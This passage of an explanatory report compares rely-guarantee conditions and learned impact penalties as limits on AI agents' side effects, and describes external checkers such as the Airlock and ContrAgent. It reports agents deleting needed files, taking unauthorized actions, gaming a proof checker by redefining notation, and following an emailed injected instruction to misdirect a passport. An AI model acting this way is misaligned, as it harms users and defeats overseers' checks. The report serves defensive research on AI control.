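# Explicit guarantee conditions and learned impact penalties as limits on an AI agent's interference

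## Two ways to limit what an agent changes for others

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by acting on its surroundings, for example by editing files, running commands, querying a database or moving a robot arm. Other people and programs often depend on the same surroundings. An agent working in a shared folder can delete a file that a colleague needs while finishing its task. To limit such interference, researchers in program verification, who prove mathematically that software meets its specification, write a *guarantee condition* that every step the agent takes must satisfy. The condition relates the state of the shared world before a step to its state afterward. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, measure how much the agent disturbs its surroundings and subtract an *impact penalty* from its reward.

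### What a task description leaves out

People who give an agent a task describe the result they want and say little about what should stay the same. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can foresee every such case. In the paper's words, an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference" to the rest, and the agent can then cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage in its task.

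The same thing happens on ordinary computers. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave four coding agents (programs in which a language model writes code and runs commands) a folder of five files and an informal request to tidy up. Two of the files were trash. Another held the only copy of the credentials for a live system, and three of the four agents deleted it. In a separate comparison, the researchers ran the agent Claude Code on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they stated what the user had authorized. The agent took out-of-scope actions in 0.0% of runs with that statement and 17.1% without it, so it was much more reliable at following stated limits than at inferring unstated ones.

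*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Across 2,211 runs of 11 models on email, calendar and ticket tasks, 15.2% included an unauthorized action with side effects, such as writing to the wrong object. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous and averaged 8.4% otherwise. On file-management tasks in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), coding agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of cases, often while appearing to complete the work.

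Some of this damage is permanent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of the 207 that described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved harm outside the project folder. Among cases where the reports showed whether the user could recover, 40% were unrecoverable. People mostly report what went badly wrong, so these figures show what kinds of damage occur but not how often they occur in everyday use.

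### States, steps and rewards

A *state* is a complete description of the shared world at one moment. A *step* is a single change by one actor from a state *s* to the next state *s′*. A *relation* between states is a test that a pair of states, one before and one after, either passes or fails.

*Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (Jones, 1983) uses relations of this kind to specify programs that share storage. With a prime marking the later value, *x′ = x* requires *x* to stay the same, and *t′ ≤ t* allows *t* to fall but never to rise. A relation can therefore permit some changes and exclude others. *Reasoning about concurrent loops and recursion with rely-guarantee rules* (Hayes, Meinicke and Jones, 2025) gives the example of a program that must remove one element from a set while other programs are also removing elements. The program guarantees that none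 of its steps removes any other element or adds a new one. That guarantee comes with a *rely condition*, which bounds the changes the program assumes others may make while it works.

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL* describes *reward* as a number indicating to the agent how good or bad the current state of the world is, and says the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Researchers usually discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives *k* steps ahead by γ*ᵏ*, where γ lies between 0 and 1. The *discounted value* of a state is the sum of the discounted rewards the agent can expect from there under its policy. The *Q-value* of an action is the discounted value of taking that action now and acting well afterwards. An agent that has learned accurate Q-values picks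 the action with the highest one.

### The frame problem

It takes far more words to state what an action leaves unchanged than what it changes. Researchers in logic-based AI described this difficulty in 1969 and named it the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two rules, one stating that painting an object gives it a new color and the other that moving it gives it a new position. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden. Classical logic does not let us conclude that the object in the garden is blue, because neither rule excludes moving from changing its color. We have to add that moving preserves color and that painting preserves position. With *M* actions and *N* properties, this requires almost *M* × *N* extra statements. Researchers wanted a default instead, the "common sense law of inertia", by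 which an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. Logicians found workable ways to formalize this default, and the article describes the technical problem as more or less solved. The wider philosophical problem of how a reasoner could determine which facts are relevant to what it has just done remains open.

Software engineers met the same difficulty. *"And nothing else"*, by Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, attributes the length and clumsiness of many formal specifications to the lack of a way to say that a procedure "changes nothing else". One answer is a *write footprint*, a list of the things a program may change. Everything outside the list must stay as it was. *Uniqueness is Separation* (O'Connor, Linares Arévalo and Rizkallah, 2023) states such a requirement for computer memory and calls it inertia. If a function neither receives nor returns a reference to a memory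 location, that location must hold the same value afterwards.

Amodei and colleagues connect the frame problem to the side effects of AI agents, as does *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018). The connection is limited because a logician who assumes inertia is describing actions whose effects are already known, while an agent chooses its own actions, and some of the available ones break the vase. A designer therefore has to bring about inertia for an agent, by blocking the disruptive actions or making them unattractive.

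### A shared workspace

A small example is enough to compare the two remedies. An agent and a colleague share a workspace that holds four things:

- a draft *d*, which the agent must edit;
- notes *n*, which belong to the colleague;
- a log *l*, to which both may append entries;
- a backup *b*, which nobody mentioned to the agent.

Storage is tight, and deleting the backup *b* would free space and make the edit easier. The agent's reward depends only on *d*, so it is the same whether or not *b* exists. If deleting *b* lets the agent finish sooner, discounting makes the earlier reward worth more, and deletion can have a higher Q-value than any slower route. Even a small time saving is therefore enough to make the agent choose deletion, without any malice or malfunction.

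A guarantee condition for this workspace might require that every step the agent takes leaves *n* unchanged and changes *l* only by adding entries at the end. An impact penalty would reduce the agent's reward in proportion to how far its actions move the workspace from the state it would have been in if the agent had done nothing.

### Interference and side effects

The two remedies have slightly different targets. *Interference* is a change by one actor to state that another actor depends on. A *side effect* is a change the agent causes that its task did not call for. If the agent overwrites the colleague's notes, it does both. If it leaves behind a scratch file that nobody will open, it causes a side effect but no interference. If the task includes recording the edit in the log, and the colleague reads the log to decide what to do next, the new entry is interference but not a side effect.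 Interference in this sense need not be harmful, so a guarantee condition has to allow acceptable interference and exclude the rest.

To decide whether a task requires a change, researchers mostly ask whether the agent could have done the task without it. On the podcast AXRP, DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna defined a side effect as an impact that is unnecessary for achieving the objective. Breaking a vase while crossing a room is therefore a side effect, but breaking eggs to make an omelette is not. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, applies a similar test. It counts an outcome as unintended only if, among other things, the user did not request it and a careful, competent agent could have finished the task without it. By that standard, making a script executable may be part of a request, but making it writable by every user on the machine generally is not. Deleting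 *b* is a side effect if the agent could have finished the edit another way. Whether it is also interference depends on whether anyone is counting on the backup, which the agent may be unable to find out.

Amodei and colleagues treat side effects as a stand-in for harm to the interests of others, which is what people care about. They note that an agent need not avoid a side effect that everyone likes. The stand-in is attractive because an agent can more easily observe that a file has disappeared than learn who needed it.

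Krakovna and colleagues use "interference" only when an agent prevents changes it did not cause, for example by pushing a dish off a conveyor belt before a hungry person can eat it. This report uses the word more broadly, to also cover actions such as overwriting a colleague's notes.

### Relation or number, written or learned

Discussions of this subject tend to contrast explicit guarantees with learned penalties, which mixes two separate distinctions. The first is whether the limit is a relation or a number. The second is whether a designer writes the limit or a system learns it by estimating it from data, feedback or training. Both relations and numbers can be either written or learned, as the workspace shows.

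| | Written by a designer | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| **Relation** | A rule that the agent's steps leave *n* unchanged | A rule inferred from edits the colleague accepted or rejected |
| **Number** | A formula that counts the files an action alters | A cost estimated from training on many editing tasks |

A relation permits or forbids each step regardless of task reward, whereas a penalty is weighed against that reward. The *penalty weight*, written λ, sets how much task reward the agent loses per unit of measured impact, and the agent will go ahead if it stands to gain more than it loses. Krakovna and colleagues consider this flexibility the advantage of penalties. A constraint that the agent must never make its starting state unreachable would forbid making the omelette however large the reward, while a well-chosen penalty would allow the omelette but stop the agent from walking through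 the vase to save a few seconds. The same flexibility worries anyone who wants the colleague's notes to be safe however large the reward. A measured number can also serve as a yes-or-no limit, as in Amodei and colleagues' suggestion of giving an agent a limited "budget" of impact.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists "define an impact regularizer" and "learn an impact regularizer" as separate proposals, where a regularizer is a penalty term. The case for learning is that side effects may be more alike across tasks than the tasks themselves. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but both should avoid knocking over furniture. Even so, many of the best-known penalties are formulas that their designers wrote by hand, including the one Krakovna and colleagues propose. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna doubted that a measure of impact could be useful without any information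 about human preferences. For example, tipping a bucket of water into a swimming pool matters only if the water was special to someone. Such preferences could enter a written formula as learned weights, so a single penalty may be partly written and partly learned.

Whether a limit is written or learned is a separate question from whether it is a relation or a penalty, but arguments about one are often mistaken for arguments about the other. People can read and dispute a guarantee condition because it is written down, so a written penalty formula has the same advantage. A guarantee condition also can't be outweighed by a large enough reward, because it is a relation. A learned rule would share that advantage if the system had learned the right rule.

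### Four questions for the comparison

The first difference between guarantee conditions and impact penalties is the range of limits each can express. "Only add to the log" is natural to write as a guarantee condition, which is a relation between two states, but awkward to write as a penalty, which is based on the distance between them. A penalty is better suited to "Make no more mess than the job needs", which is awkward to write as a guarantee condition.

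Someone also has to list the protected state, the parts of the workspace that the agent must leave alone or may change only in stated ways. The guarantee condition above does not mention *b*, so an agent could delete the backup and still satisfy it. A write footprint containing only *d* and the end of *l* would protect *b* even if nobody knew it existed, but would also forbid any temporary file the edit needs. A penalty protects *b* only if its measure counts the loss of a file that nobody named.

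Optimization pressure is how hard training or planning searches for behavior that scores well, including behavior the designer did not foresee. A rule against deleting a backup may work until an agent searches hard enough to find that overwriting the backup with an empty file frees the same space.

The remaining option is to combine the two methods, for example by putting the colleague's notes under a guarantee and penalizing changes to everything else. Whether the combination keeps the strengths of both depends on how they interact.

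## The case for stating a guarantee

Cliff Jones proposed guarantee conditions in the early 1980s because programmers were checking for interference too late. Susan Owicki and David Gries had published the best-known method in 1976. A programmer using it first proves each program correct as if it ran alone, writing down what must be true between one step and the next. The programmer then checks that no step of either program can falsify a statement in the other's proof. If each program has 100 steps and 100 such statements, this takes 20,000 checks, and the programmer can't start them until both programs are written.

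Jones argued that the Owicki-Gries method is unsuitable for building large systems, because the designers' work depends on "some final test whose failure might expose an erroneous assumption". His later lecture slides, *Reasoning about Interference (or lack thereof)* (2016), called the method "post facto" and "non compositional". "Non compositional" means that nobody can determine whether one program is correct without reading the other. This problem is worse with an AI agent, because its steps are not written down for anyone to read before it takes them.

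Jones instead proposed writing the permitted interference into each program's specification and checking that the specifications are compatible before anyone writes the programs.

### The four parts of a specification

The table gives the four parts of a rely-guarantee specification for the agent in the shared workspace. The agent edits the draft *d*, a colleague keeps notes *n*, and both append to the log *l*. The symbol ≼ means "is a prefix of", so *l* ≼ *l′* requires the new log *l′* to begin with the entire old log *l*.

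| Part | What it covers | For the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | The starting state | *d* exists |
| Rely condition | Every step by anyone else | *d′* = *d* and *l* ≼ *l′* |
| Guarantee condition | Every step by the agent | *n′* = *n* and *l* ≼ *l′* |
| Postcondition | The whole run, from first state to last | *d* contains the requested edit |

Hayes (2016), in *Generalised rely-guarantee concurrency*, writes this as {*p*, *r*} *c* {*g*, *q*}, where *c* is the program. The program meets its specification if, whenever a run starts in a state satisfying *p* and every step by others satisfies *r*, each of the program's own steps satisfies *g* and the run's first and last states together satisfy *q*. The developer may assume *p* and *r*, and must ensure *g* and *q*.

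Jones also defined how to read a specification that omits these conditions. Without a rely condition, the developer assumes that nobody else changes anything. Without a guarantee condition, the program may change anything. Two programs specified this way are incompatible, because each is designed on the assumption that the other changes nothing, yet both are allowed to change anything. An informal request to tidy a folder creates the same problem between an agent and its colleagues.

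If others break the rely condition, Jones's specification places no further requirement on the program. This looks like a serious loophole for an agent, which would be free to overwrite the notes as soon as the colleague touched the draft. A designer can close it by imposing the guarantee separately. *Distributive Laws for Parallel Composition in Rely-Guarantee Concurrency* (Hayes and Meinicke, 2026) defines a guarantee on its own as a restriction on the program's steps that allows any steps by others. The agent can keep this guarantee because nothing the colleague does can force it to change *n* or shorten *l*. If someone else keeps rewriting *d*, the agent may be unable to finish the edit, but it would then fail to reach the postcondition without breaking the guarantee.

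### Following a run step by step

To apply these conditions, we label each step in a run with the actor who took it. The guarantee covers the agent's steps, and the rely condition covers everyone else's.

1. The agent edits *d*. The guarantee allows this because *n* and *l* stay the same.
2. The colleague rewrites *n*. The agent's rely allows this because it restricts only changes to *d* and *l*.
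3. The colleague appends entry 13 to the log. The rely allows this too.
4. The agent adds an entry of its own to a copy of the log that it read before step 3, and saves that copy over the original. This breaks the guarantee, because the colleague's entry 13 has gone.

The agent meant only to append. But the guarantee compares the state just before a step with the state just after it, and the agent's copy was out of date by the time it took the step. Jones ran into the same problem in one of his own examples, a program that finds the first item in a list that passes a test. Several tasks search different parts of the list and share a variable *t*, which holds the lowest position found so far. Each task guarantees that it will change *t* only by lowering it to a position that passes the test. If one task reads *t* as 10 and finds a match at position 7, but another task lowers *t* to 5 before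 the first writes its 7, that write raises *t* and breaks the guarantee.

Jones solved this by handing *t* to a separate program that receives proposed values and keeps a new one only if it is lower than the current one. The agent needs something similar, such as a command that appends to the log in a single step or a lock that keeps others out while the agent saves. The guarantee doesn't supply either, but it shows the designer that one is needed.

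### Why a rely must cover no steps and many

While a program is paused, others may take any number of steps. Jones wanted the developer to be able to assume that the states before and after the pause satisfy the rely condition, however long the pause was. The rely condition therefore has to be *reflexive*, meaning that it accepts any state paired with itself, because the others may have done nothing. It also has to be *transitive*, meaning that if it accepts a change from *s* to *s′* and another from *s′* to *s″*, it accepts the change from *s* to *s″*.

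Jones required guarantees to be reflexive (a step that changes nothing is permitted) and transitive (the combined result of two permitted steps is also permitted), because another program may look at the shared state only occasionally and see the combined result of many steps. "The log only gains entries at the end" meets both requirements. "The log gains at most one entry" is reflexive but not transitive, since two permitted steps can add two entries.

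A developer also needs to know which beliefs about the shared state are safe to keep. Vafeiadis and Parkinson (2007), in *A marriage of rely/guarantee and separation logic*, call an assertion *stable* under a relation if no change that the relation allows can turn it from true to false. A stable assertion that is true therefore stays true after any number of these changes. If others may only append to a log, "the log has at least 40 entries" is stable, but "the log has exactly 40 entries" is not, even if it was true when the program last read the log. Rely-guarantee proofs may use only stable assertions as preconditions and postconditions, so the developer has to weaken an unstable belief until it is stable or find another way to do the job.

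### The parallel rule

The *parallel rule* gives the conditions under which two programs can run side by side. Treat each relation as the set of changes it accepts. Let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be the two relies, *G*₁ and *G*₂ the two guarantees, and *R* the changes that anyone else might make. The rule requires that

- *R* ∪ *G*₂ ⊆ *R*₁, so that the first program can tolerate everything the second program and outsiders may do;
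- *R* ∪ *G*₁ ⊆ *R*₂, so that the second program can tolerate everything the first program and outsiders may do.

Each program's guarantee must imply the other's rely. If both implications hold and each program meets its own specification, every step by either program lies in *G*₁ ∪ *G*₂, and both postconditions hold if both programs finish. The two developers can check the implications by comparing two pairs of relations, without seeing each other's code.

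This reasoning looks circular because each program meets its guarantee only if the other does. *Operational methods in semantics* (Amadio, 2025) avoids the circularity by considering the earliest step that breaks a guarantee. If the first program took that step, every earlier step by the second program satisfied *G*₂ and every earlier step by outsiders satisfied *R*, so the first program had encountered only interference allowed by *R*₁. Its specification therefore still applied, and that specification rules out the violating step. The same argument applies to the second program. Since neither program can commit the first violation, no violation can occur.

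The proof works because a program that breaks its guarantee does so at a particular step. But if a program is only required to finish eventually, there is no first moment at which it has failed. Two programs can each wait forever for the other without either taking a forbidden step, and Jones acknowledged that the 1983 rules did not handle such deadlocks.

### What the colleague can believe about the log

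Suppose the colleague has read the log and believes that line 12 contains X, perhaps a decision that the colleague's next task depends on. We can show that this belief stays true however many steps the agent takes.

The agent guarantees that *n′* = *n* and *l* ≼ *l′*. The second part means that *l′* consists of *l* followed by some list *m* of new entries, which may be empty. The colleague's belief has two parts: *l* has at least 12 entries, and the twelfth is X. After one step by the agent,

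- *l′* has at least as many entries as *l*, and so at least 12;
- the first entries of *l′* are exactly those of *l*, so its twelfth entry is still X.

The belief is therefore stable under the guarantee. If it is true after *k* of the agent's steps, it is true after *k* + 1, and so after any number of later steps. The calculation does not depend on the agent's task, code or motives.

A failed proof is just as useful. Suppose the designer had promised only that the log would never get shorter. The agent could then change line 12 and keep the promise, so the second bullet would no longer follow. Even the stronger guarantee doesn't protect the belief that the last line of the log contains X, because the agent may append to the log. It also doesn't protect the belief that the backup *b* still exists. A colleague who tries to prove that the backup is safe will find this gap before the agent starts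 work.

The parallel rule also requires a guarantee from the colleague. If the colleague guarantees to leave *d* alone and only append to *l*, that implies the agent's rely, and the agent's guarantee implies a colleague's rely of *n′* = *n* and *l* ≼ *l′*. Outsiders must satisfy both relies too, so a nightly job that deletes old log entries would break the arrangement even if the agent and the colleague both kept their guarantees.

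A third party can also rely on the rule. The pair may change both *d* and *n* between them, but every step by either one preserves *l* ≼ *l′*. An auditor who reads only the log can therefore treat the pair as one actor that never rewrites an entry.

### Ownership as the default

A plain guarantee leaves the backup unprotected. It is also a condition on the entire shared state, so a developer has to check every update against it, even updates that obviously affect nobody. Jones offered a partial shorthand, in which a program with read-only access to a variable implicitly guarantees not to change it. *Separation logic*, which other researchers developed around 2000 to reason about computer memory, goes further by making non-interference the default.

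In separation logic, a program may touch only the memory it owns. The formula *P* ∗ *Q* describes a memory that divides into two parts with no overlap, one satisfying *P* and the other *Q*. The *frame rule* lets a developer prove something about a program using only the part of memory it works on. If the program turns a memory satisfying *P* into one satisfying *Q*, it also turns one satisfying *P* ∗ *S* into one satisfying *Q* ∗ *S*, for any condition *S* on memory the program doesn't own. The developer doesn't have to list what that other memory contains. Two programs that own separate parts of memory can run in parallel with no further checks.

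Vafeiadis and Parkinson use a parallel version of quicksort, a standard sorting program, to show how much writing separation logic saves. The program divides a list into two segments and sorts both at once. With relies and guarantees, the developer has to state a guarantee that each half of the program changes nothing outside its own segment, and a rely that the other half leaves that segment alone. With separation logic, the developer states that the segments are separate and needs neither condition.

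The same rules would protect the backup, as a write footprint does, because an agent that owns only *d* may not delete *b*. Ownership is less rigid than a footprint, though, because a program owns any memory it creates and may later dispose of it. An agent under such a rule could make a scratch file for the edit and delete it afterwards.

Pure ownership cannot handle the log, since the agent and the colleague both write to it. *Concurrent separation logic* deals with shared memory by attaching an invariant to it, a condition that must be true whenever no program is updating it. O'Hearn's *Resources, Concurrency, and Local Reasoning* traces the idea to Edsger Dijkstra's suggestion in the 1960s that processes should behave independently except at rare moments of synchronization. An invariant describes one state at a time, so it cannot directly express "nobody rewrites old log entries," which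 compares two states. A developer who has only invariants must add variables that record what the log used to contain.

Jones (2014), in *Concurrency, Rely/Guarantee and Separation Logic*, repeats O'Hearn's suggestion to use separation logic for proving that programs never race to access the same data, and rely-guarantee reasoning for programs that do race. Most shared workspaces contain both situations, so Vafeiadis and Parkinson combined the two methods in a logic called RGSep. It divides the state into local parts, each belonging to one program, and a shared part that all programs can reach. RGSep uses ownership for the local parts and applies relies and guarantees only to the shared part.

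In RGSep, a guarantee is a list of permitted actions, each of which replaces one piece of the shared state with another and leaves the rest unchanged. For the workspace, we would make *d* local to the agent and *n* local to the colleague, and put *l* in the shared part with a single permitted action, "append an entry". The agent's guarantee then needs one clause instead of two, because the agent no longer has to promise anything about *n*. Only beliefs about the log need a stability check. The agent still may not touch the backup.

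The boundary between local and shared can also move during a run. Vafeiadis and Parkinson describe a lock that protects an object. Acquiring the lock moves the object out of the shared part and makes it local to the holder, and releasing the lock puts it back. If the agent and the colleague both needed to edit *d*, they could take turns holding a lock on it, and whoever held the lock could work on the draft without considering the other until releasing it. Vafeiadis and Parkinson used the logic to verify a linked list that many programs modify at once, including the steps that free the memory of deleted items. Those steps are a demanding test because freeing an item too early would destroy something another program was still reading.

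### What others can build on the promise

Supporters value stated guarantees first because other people can plan around them. One of Jones's examples resembles the tidying jobs given to coding agents. A program records which items are equivalent by arranging them in trees, where equivalent items share a root. Long branches slow down searches, so a cleanup program continually shortens them while other programs use the trees. It guarantees that every item keeps its root and that no two items on a branch swap order. That guarantee is all the searching programs need to get correct answers, even though the links they follow keep changing. Jones was pleasantly surprised by how little the programs had to coordinate their steps.

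Jones pointed out that the cleanup program would also meet its specification if it did nothing, because its only purpose is speed. A guarantee only limits harm, so any requirement that the program be useful has to come from the rest of the specification.

A guarantee is also a yes-or-no test of each step. Anyone who has the states before and after the step can check whether *n′* = *n* and *l* ≼ *l′*, without knowing the agent's reward or choosing a penalty weight. If something goes wrong, the record of the run shows which actor broke which condition and when. A program outside the agent could even test a proposed step before it runs. But the test uses only those two states and not the earlier steps, so a guarantee cannot require that something happen exactly once, as Hayes notes.

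The third attraction is that guarantees scale to many actors. In *A Guide to Rely/Guarantee Thinking*, Hayes and Jones present the method as a compositional approach to designing programs that share variables, so developers can reason about the whole from the specifications of its parts. Hayes and Meinicke illustrate this with an ancient method for finding prime numbers. The programs share a set that starts with every whole number from 2 to *N*. For each *i* from 2 up to the square root of *N*, one program removes the multiples of *i* (2*i*, 3*i* and so on). With *N* = 100, nine programs work on the set at once. Each relies on the others never to add numbers to the set, and guarantees that it will remove only multiples of its own *i*.

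When all the programs have finished, their postconditions ensure that no multiples are left, and their guarantees ensure that no primes have been removed. Without the guarantees, any program could satisfy its postcondition by emptying the set, just as an agent could free disk space by deleting everything in reach.

Using a proof assistant to check their reasoning, Hayes and Meinicke also prove that imposing a guarantee on a group of programs is equivalent to imposing it on each member. This is not generally true of a rely, because an assumption about outsiders does not cover what the members do to one another, but it becomes true if the group's guarantee implies its rely.

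A large team of agents needs fewer compatibility checks if every agent relies on the same relation. If each of ten agents has its own rely and guarantee, someone has to compare 90 ordered pairs. With a common relation, such as "nobody rewrites old log entries", someone only has to check that each of the ten guarantees implies it. An eleventh agent adds one more check.

Even for ordinary programs, earlier proofs can't always be reused. Jones replaced the shared variable *t* in the search program with two variables, one for even positions and one for odd, and had to prove again that the tasks could coexist. The new version relied on facts that the old specification could not express. Jones also conceded that "two examples do not make a development method", though later researchers have worked through many more examples and checked the underlying theory by machine.

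A larger problem with applying these results to AI agents is that the parallel rule assumes each actor meets its specification. Jones expected developers to prove this from the program's text, but nobody can yet do so for an agent whose next step comes from a large language model. The colleague's belief about line 12 is therefore only as reliable as whatever makes the agent keep to its guarantee.

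## Holding an AI agent to a stated guarantee

Nobody can prove that an agent built on a language model will keep its guarantee. The model computes each action from billions of learned numbers and whatever it has just read, which may include instructions that an attacker planted in an email. Training can only make the agent more likely to keep its guarantee.

The alternative is to enforce the promise from outside the agent. A *checker* is a program that sits between the agent and the shared world, tests each proposed action against a stated condition, and runs only those that pass. The colleague who believes that line 12 of the log contains X then depends on the checker rather than on the agent, which may be careless or even hostile.

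### A proof with every call

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, run the agent inside a program they call the Airlock. The agent reasons as usual but can act only by calling tools, such as one that books a hotel room or sends a document. It must attach to each call a mathematical proof that the call cannot break an agreed contract. If the proof is correct, the Airlock runs the call. If not, the Airlock blocks the call and returns an error message, and the agent can try again. Finding a proof may take a long search, but checking one is quick. Because the agent does the searching, the part of the system that everyone has to trust stays small.

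Their main example is a family that hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family cannot inspect the agent, and the agency may earn commissions from certain hotels. The two sides agree on clauses that must hold at every moment:

- committed spending, including fees, is at most 2,000 euros;
- the passport goes only to the consulate;
- every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

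The Airlock holds the passport and a 300-euro payment for the agency. A language model rates the hotels, using a prompt that both sides fixed when they signed.

Each tool comes with a *tool model*, a relation D(*i*, *s*, *s′*) that covers every state *s′* the world might pass through while the tool runs with input *i* from state *s*. It must include half-finished states and the states that result from any answer an outside service could give or any change other people make in the meantime. It may also include states that never occur.

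The Airlock combines the clauses with the tool model to produce the *obligation*, the statement that the agent must prove. Write C(*s*) for "*s* satisfies every clause". The agent sees only part of the state, so its proof has to cover every state *s* that matches what it sees and satisfies C. For each of these it must show that

- D(*i*, *s*, *s′*) holds for at least one *s′*;
- C(*s′*) holds for every *s′* with D(*i*, *s*, *s′*).

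Without the requirement of at least one outcome, the agent could run a call about which nobody had established anything. If the tool model had no outcomes for that call, "every outcome satisfies the clauses" would be trivially true.

Suppose the agent has not yet committed any money and asks to book one night at Hotel Aurora, rated 8, for 900 euros. The amount in a booking request caps the charge, fees included, so committed spending cannot exceed 900 euros in any outcome. A short proof is enough because this is below the 2,000 limit, the rating is above 7, and the request doesn't share the passport. If the agent then asked for a second room at 1,200 euros, the total could reach 2,100, so the obligation would be false and no proof would exist.

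Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the contract with an agent that tries to cheat. The agent asks to book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission but has no rating, and the Airlock rejects the call. It then requests a rating and gets a 5, and a second request returns the same recorded 5. When the agent tries to follow an emailed instruction to send the passport to a different address, the Airlock rejects that call too, because the recipient is not the consulate. The Airlock tests only what each call could do, so it rejects these calls without detecting the commission or the attack.

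Once the agent can prove that it has booked all three nights and obtained the visa, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days run out, the Airlock refunds the family. The payment adds an incentive to be useful, which the clauses don't provide.

### Changes while the agent is thinking

The world can change while the agent writes its proof, so the Airlock repeatedly reads the state and runs a *control step*, which waits, corrects the state or ends the contract. Each request specifies a maximum number of control steps, and its proof must cover every state that could arise within that number.

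This would prevent the mistake in the shared workspace, where the agent overwrote the colleague's new entry by saving an out-of-date copy of the log. Suppose a clause requires the log to keep every past entry, and the models allow for the colleague adding one at any time. The proof must then cover states in which the save would destroy an entry, so the agent cannot prove that the save is safe. It can prove that a tool that appends in a single step is safe.

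The Airlock also writes the obligation, because an agent that wrote it could redefine the notation so that the obligation meant only "true" and then prove that. According to Ciliberto and colleagues, agents have already done this to a system that accepts proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics.

A simpler checker would apply a fixed rule to each call, such as a cap of 600 euros a night, which keeps three nights within the 2,000-euro budget. But that cap also forbids one night at 900 euros followed by two at 500, which the obligation permits because the total is only 1,900. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that no safe rule can permit a call that the obligation excludes, provided the rule uses the same tool models and view of the state.

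### What the theorem assumes

The compliance theorem states that every clause of the contract holds at every instant from the contract's start to its close, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. The theorem requires the first four assumptions in this table. The other three extend the result from the Airlock's description of the state to the actual world, and to every possible agent.

| Assumption | What must be true | What it concerns |
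|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The proof checker accepts only proofs of true statements | The Airlock |
| Coverage | Each tool model includes every state that can really occur, counting changes by others | The world |
| Control | The control step starts the contract in a state that satisfies the clauses, and preserves them between calls | The Airlock |
| Integrity | The Airlock follows its procedure and runs exactly the call that the agent proved safe | The Airlock |
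| Fidelity | The state correctly describes the world | The world |
| Adequacy | Whenever the described state satisfies the clauses, the world is safe in the sense the parties intended | The world |
| Isolation | The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent's access |

The argument goes step by step, like the earlier one about line 12. The contract starts in a state that satisfies the clauses. If an operation begins in such a state, an accepted proof shows that every outcome in the tool model also satisfies the clauses, and coverage ensures that the real outcome is one of those outcomes. The next operation therefore begins in such a state too.

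None of the assumptions is about the agent's honesty, goals or skill. Isolation restricts what the agent can reach, and an operator can arrange it with a sandbox. Engineers can inspect the Airlock and prove properties of its code. Coverage, fidelity and adequacy are harder to establish because they require a description to match the world, which no proof about the description can show.

Coverage would fail in the workspace if the model for "save the draft" allowed changes only to *d*, but the editing program also reformatted every other file in the folder. The agent's proof would be correct and the Airlock would accept it, but the colleague's notes would still change. Fidelity would fail if a hotel charged 950 euros for a room that the Airlock had recorded at 900. Adequacy would fail if the contract required a flight and a hotel but did not require their dates to match.

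A designer can make coverage more likely by adding outcomes to a tool model, but each added outcome is another case in which the call might break a clause. If the model allowed for everything anyone could do to the folder, the agent could never prove a call safe. Coverage therefore serves as a rely condition, because it limits what others may do. Ciliberto and colleagues draw this connection for a shared account, where the tool model covers every withdrawal the others may make under an agreed limit and the contract leaves enough room in the budget for those withdrawals.

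Facts can also go out of date. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) describes an agent that checks a passport application and records that it is ready. The user then edits a required field. The successful check is still among the messages the agent works from, but it applies to the earlier draft and no longer justifies submitting the form.

Alglave and Cousot also work out what a checker can safely conclude from incomplete observations. A sound checker accepts an action only if the action is acceptable in every possible world that matches the observations. Suppose a rule forbids the agent from deleting a file someone is counting on. If nothing in the workspace shows whether anyone is counting on the backup *b*, the checker must refuse the deletion, even when nobody wants *b*. The designer has to supply the set of possible worlds, and the result gives no protection in a world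 the designer left out.

### Rules about a sequence of calls

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, do without proofs from the agent. Their checker, ContrAgent, follows the sequence of tool calls and tests each new one against rules in *temporal logic*, a notation with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A contract has two parts: an assumption about the agent's environment, which includes users, tool results and other agents, and a guarantee about the agent's own behavior. At any moment it has one of three verdicts:

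- FAIL means that the agent has broken the guarantee in a way that nothing later can repair.
- IDLE means that the environment has permanently broken the assumption.
- ACTIVE covers everything else, including a duty that the agent has yet to perform.

Suppose the contract forbids refunds before an approval and limits them to $42. If the agent has approval and proposes a $50 refund, the verdict would become FAIL, so ContrAgent blocks the call before any money moves. Under a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every refund, the contract stays ACTIVE after an unconfirmed refund, because the confirmation may still come, and fails only if the session ends without one.

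An IDLE contract can no longer fail. Jones's specifications have the same loophole when a rely condition is broken. ContrAgent narrows the loophole by withholding user inputs and tool results that would break an assumption, but it cannot undo what a tool has already done or stop a colleague from editing the files directly. A designer can avoid the problem by writing a guarantee with no assumption, as in the refund example.

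Xiao and colleagues ran their live test on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
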